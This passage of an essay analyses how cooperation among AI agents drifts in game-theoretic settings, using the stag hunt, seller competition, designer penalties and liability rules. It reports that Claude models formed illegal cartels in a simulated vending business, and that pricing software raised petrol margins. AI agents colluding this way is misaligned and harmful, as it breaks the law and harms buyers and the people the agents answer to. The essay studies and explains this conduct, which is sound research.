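| Drift away from cooperation | No | Yes |
| Agentic alignment drift | No | Usually |
| Decline over long runs | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Loss of constraints | Yes | Sometimes |
| Stable error from a wrong model | Yes | Yes, through mistaken beliefs |

### Is the selfish objective the bug?

Someone could object that the defect is the objective itself, because it ignores everybody else. This is right when one developer controls all the agents and wants the best total result. That developer should have trained the agents on the total result, and the audit should have used that total as its standard.

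The objection is weaker when the agents have different owners. Each owner may want what the selfish agent delivers, and an owner who changes only their own agent's objective may leave that agent open to exploitation, as happened to the language models trained on summed rewards. The same selfish objective also led to full cooperation when learners kept changing partners, so if it is a bug, it harms the group only in some settings.

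Whether a well-aligned agent could still drift depends on what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues distinguish two meanings. In the narrower one, an aligned agent acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for, so two aligned agents can still face a prisoner's dilemma if the people they serve do. In the broader one, an aligned agent does what is good, which presumably includes caring about what happens to others.

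Broad alignment would remove the prisoner's dilemma, but not every trap. In the stag hunt, a selfish player needs to be more than 75% sure that the other will hunt stag before hunting it too, while a player who cares about the total payoff needs to be only 37.5% sure. Hunting hare together is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to stag alone lowers the total from 6 to 3.

### Is the designer of the game at fault?

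Often, somebody designed the game. Regulators set the rules that led to the halibut race, and ended it by changing them. Pierucci and colleagues propose a similar remedy for AI agents, in which a governing system would monitor the agents and subtract a penalty from the payoff of any that broke its rules. If the penalty is larger than what any agent would gain by leaving the best joint outcome, that outcome becomes an equilibrium, as with fines in the public goods game.

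The good equilibrium may not be the only one. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by leaving the stag while the others hunt it, so even a tiny penalty for leaving is enough to keep cooperation stable, but the group can still end up hunting hare. The designer may therefore have to help the agents reach the good equilibrium as well as make it stable.

Some games have no designer. Nobody set the payoffs for the marine bacteria described earlier, and two companies' purchasing agents may meet under rules that neither company chose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority has the standing to impose better rules on countries. The objection that the designer is at fault holds where someone could have foreseen the problem and had the power to change the payoffs. It places the fault outside the agents, so it is compatible with the claim that none of them is defective.

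### When the loss of cooperation helps others

Drift leaves the agents worse off, but other people may gain. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If they cooperate by selling 3 units each, the price is $6 and each earns $18. Either could then earn $20.25 by selling 4.5 units while the other still sells 3. If both keep adjusting to what the other sells, they end up selling 4 units each, the price falls to $4, and each earns $16.

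Each seller has lost $2. The buyers' gain from trading (the most they would have paid minus what they did pay) has risen from $18 to $32. A regulator would welcome this drift and worry about anything that might stop it. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing programs in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Unwanted cooperation can also simply result from one developer's choices. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes Claude models that formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending business. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make the models resistant to hostile agents. When the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. An investigator who blamed the market's structure would have missed a cause that the developer could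 fix.

### Responsibility

Even if no agent is defective, it may still be possible to say who caused the loss, who should pay for it and who could prevent the next one, though these may be different people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, warns that some outcomes have no single point of failure. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) makes a similar point, that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers.

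Hammond and colleagues mention one legal approach to shared harm, joint and several liability, which lets an injured party recover the whole amount from any one of those responsible. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. The corporate model suits a team of agents with one owner better than rivals who have never agreed to act together.

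Liability could also prevent drift if it made each party pay for the harm it causes. When Ann left mutual cooperation in the first example, she gained 2 points and Ben lost 3. If she had owed him those 3 points, defecting would have left her 1 point worse off, and she would have had no reason to do it. This works only if someone can measure the harm and trace it to whoever caused it, which is simple with two players and much harder with thousands.

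Hammond and colleagues add that developers and users may escape liability for a harm they neither intended nor had reason to expect. Anyone who knows the game and the agents' learning rules can predict drift, but a developer who has tested only their own agent may know neither the game nor the other agents. The claim that the harm was unexpected becomes much weaker once someone has restarted the group from cooperation, seen cooperation decline again and told the people who run the group.
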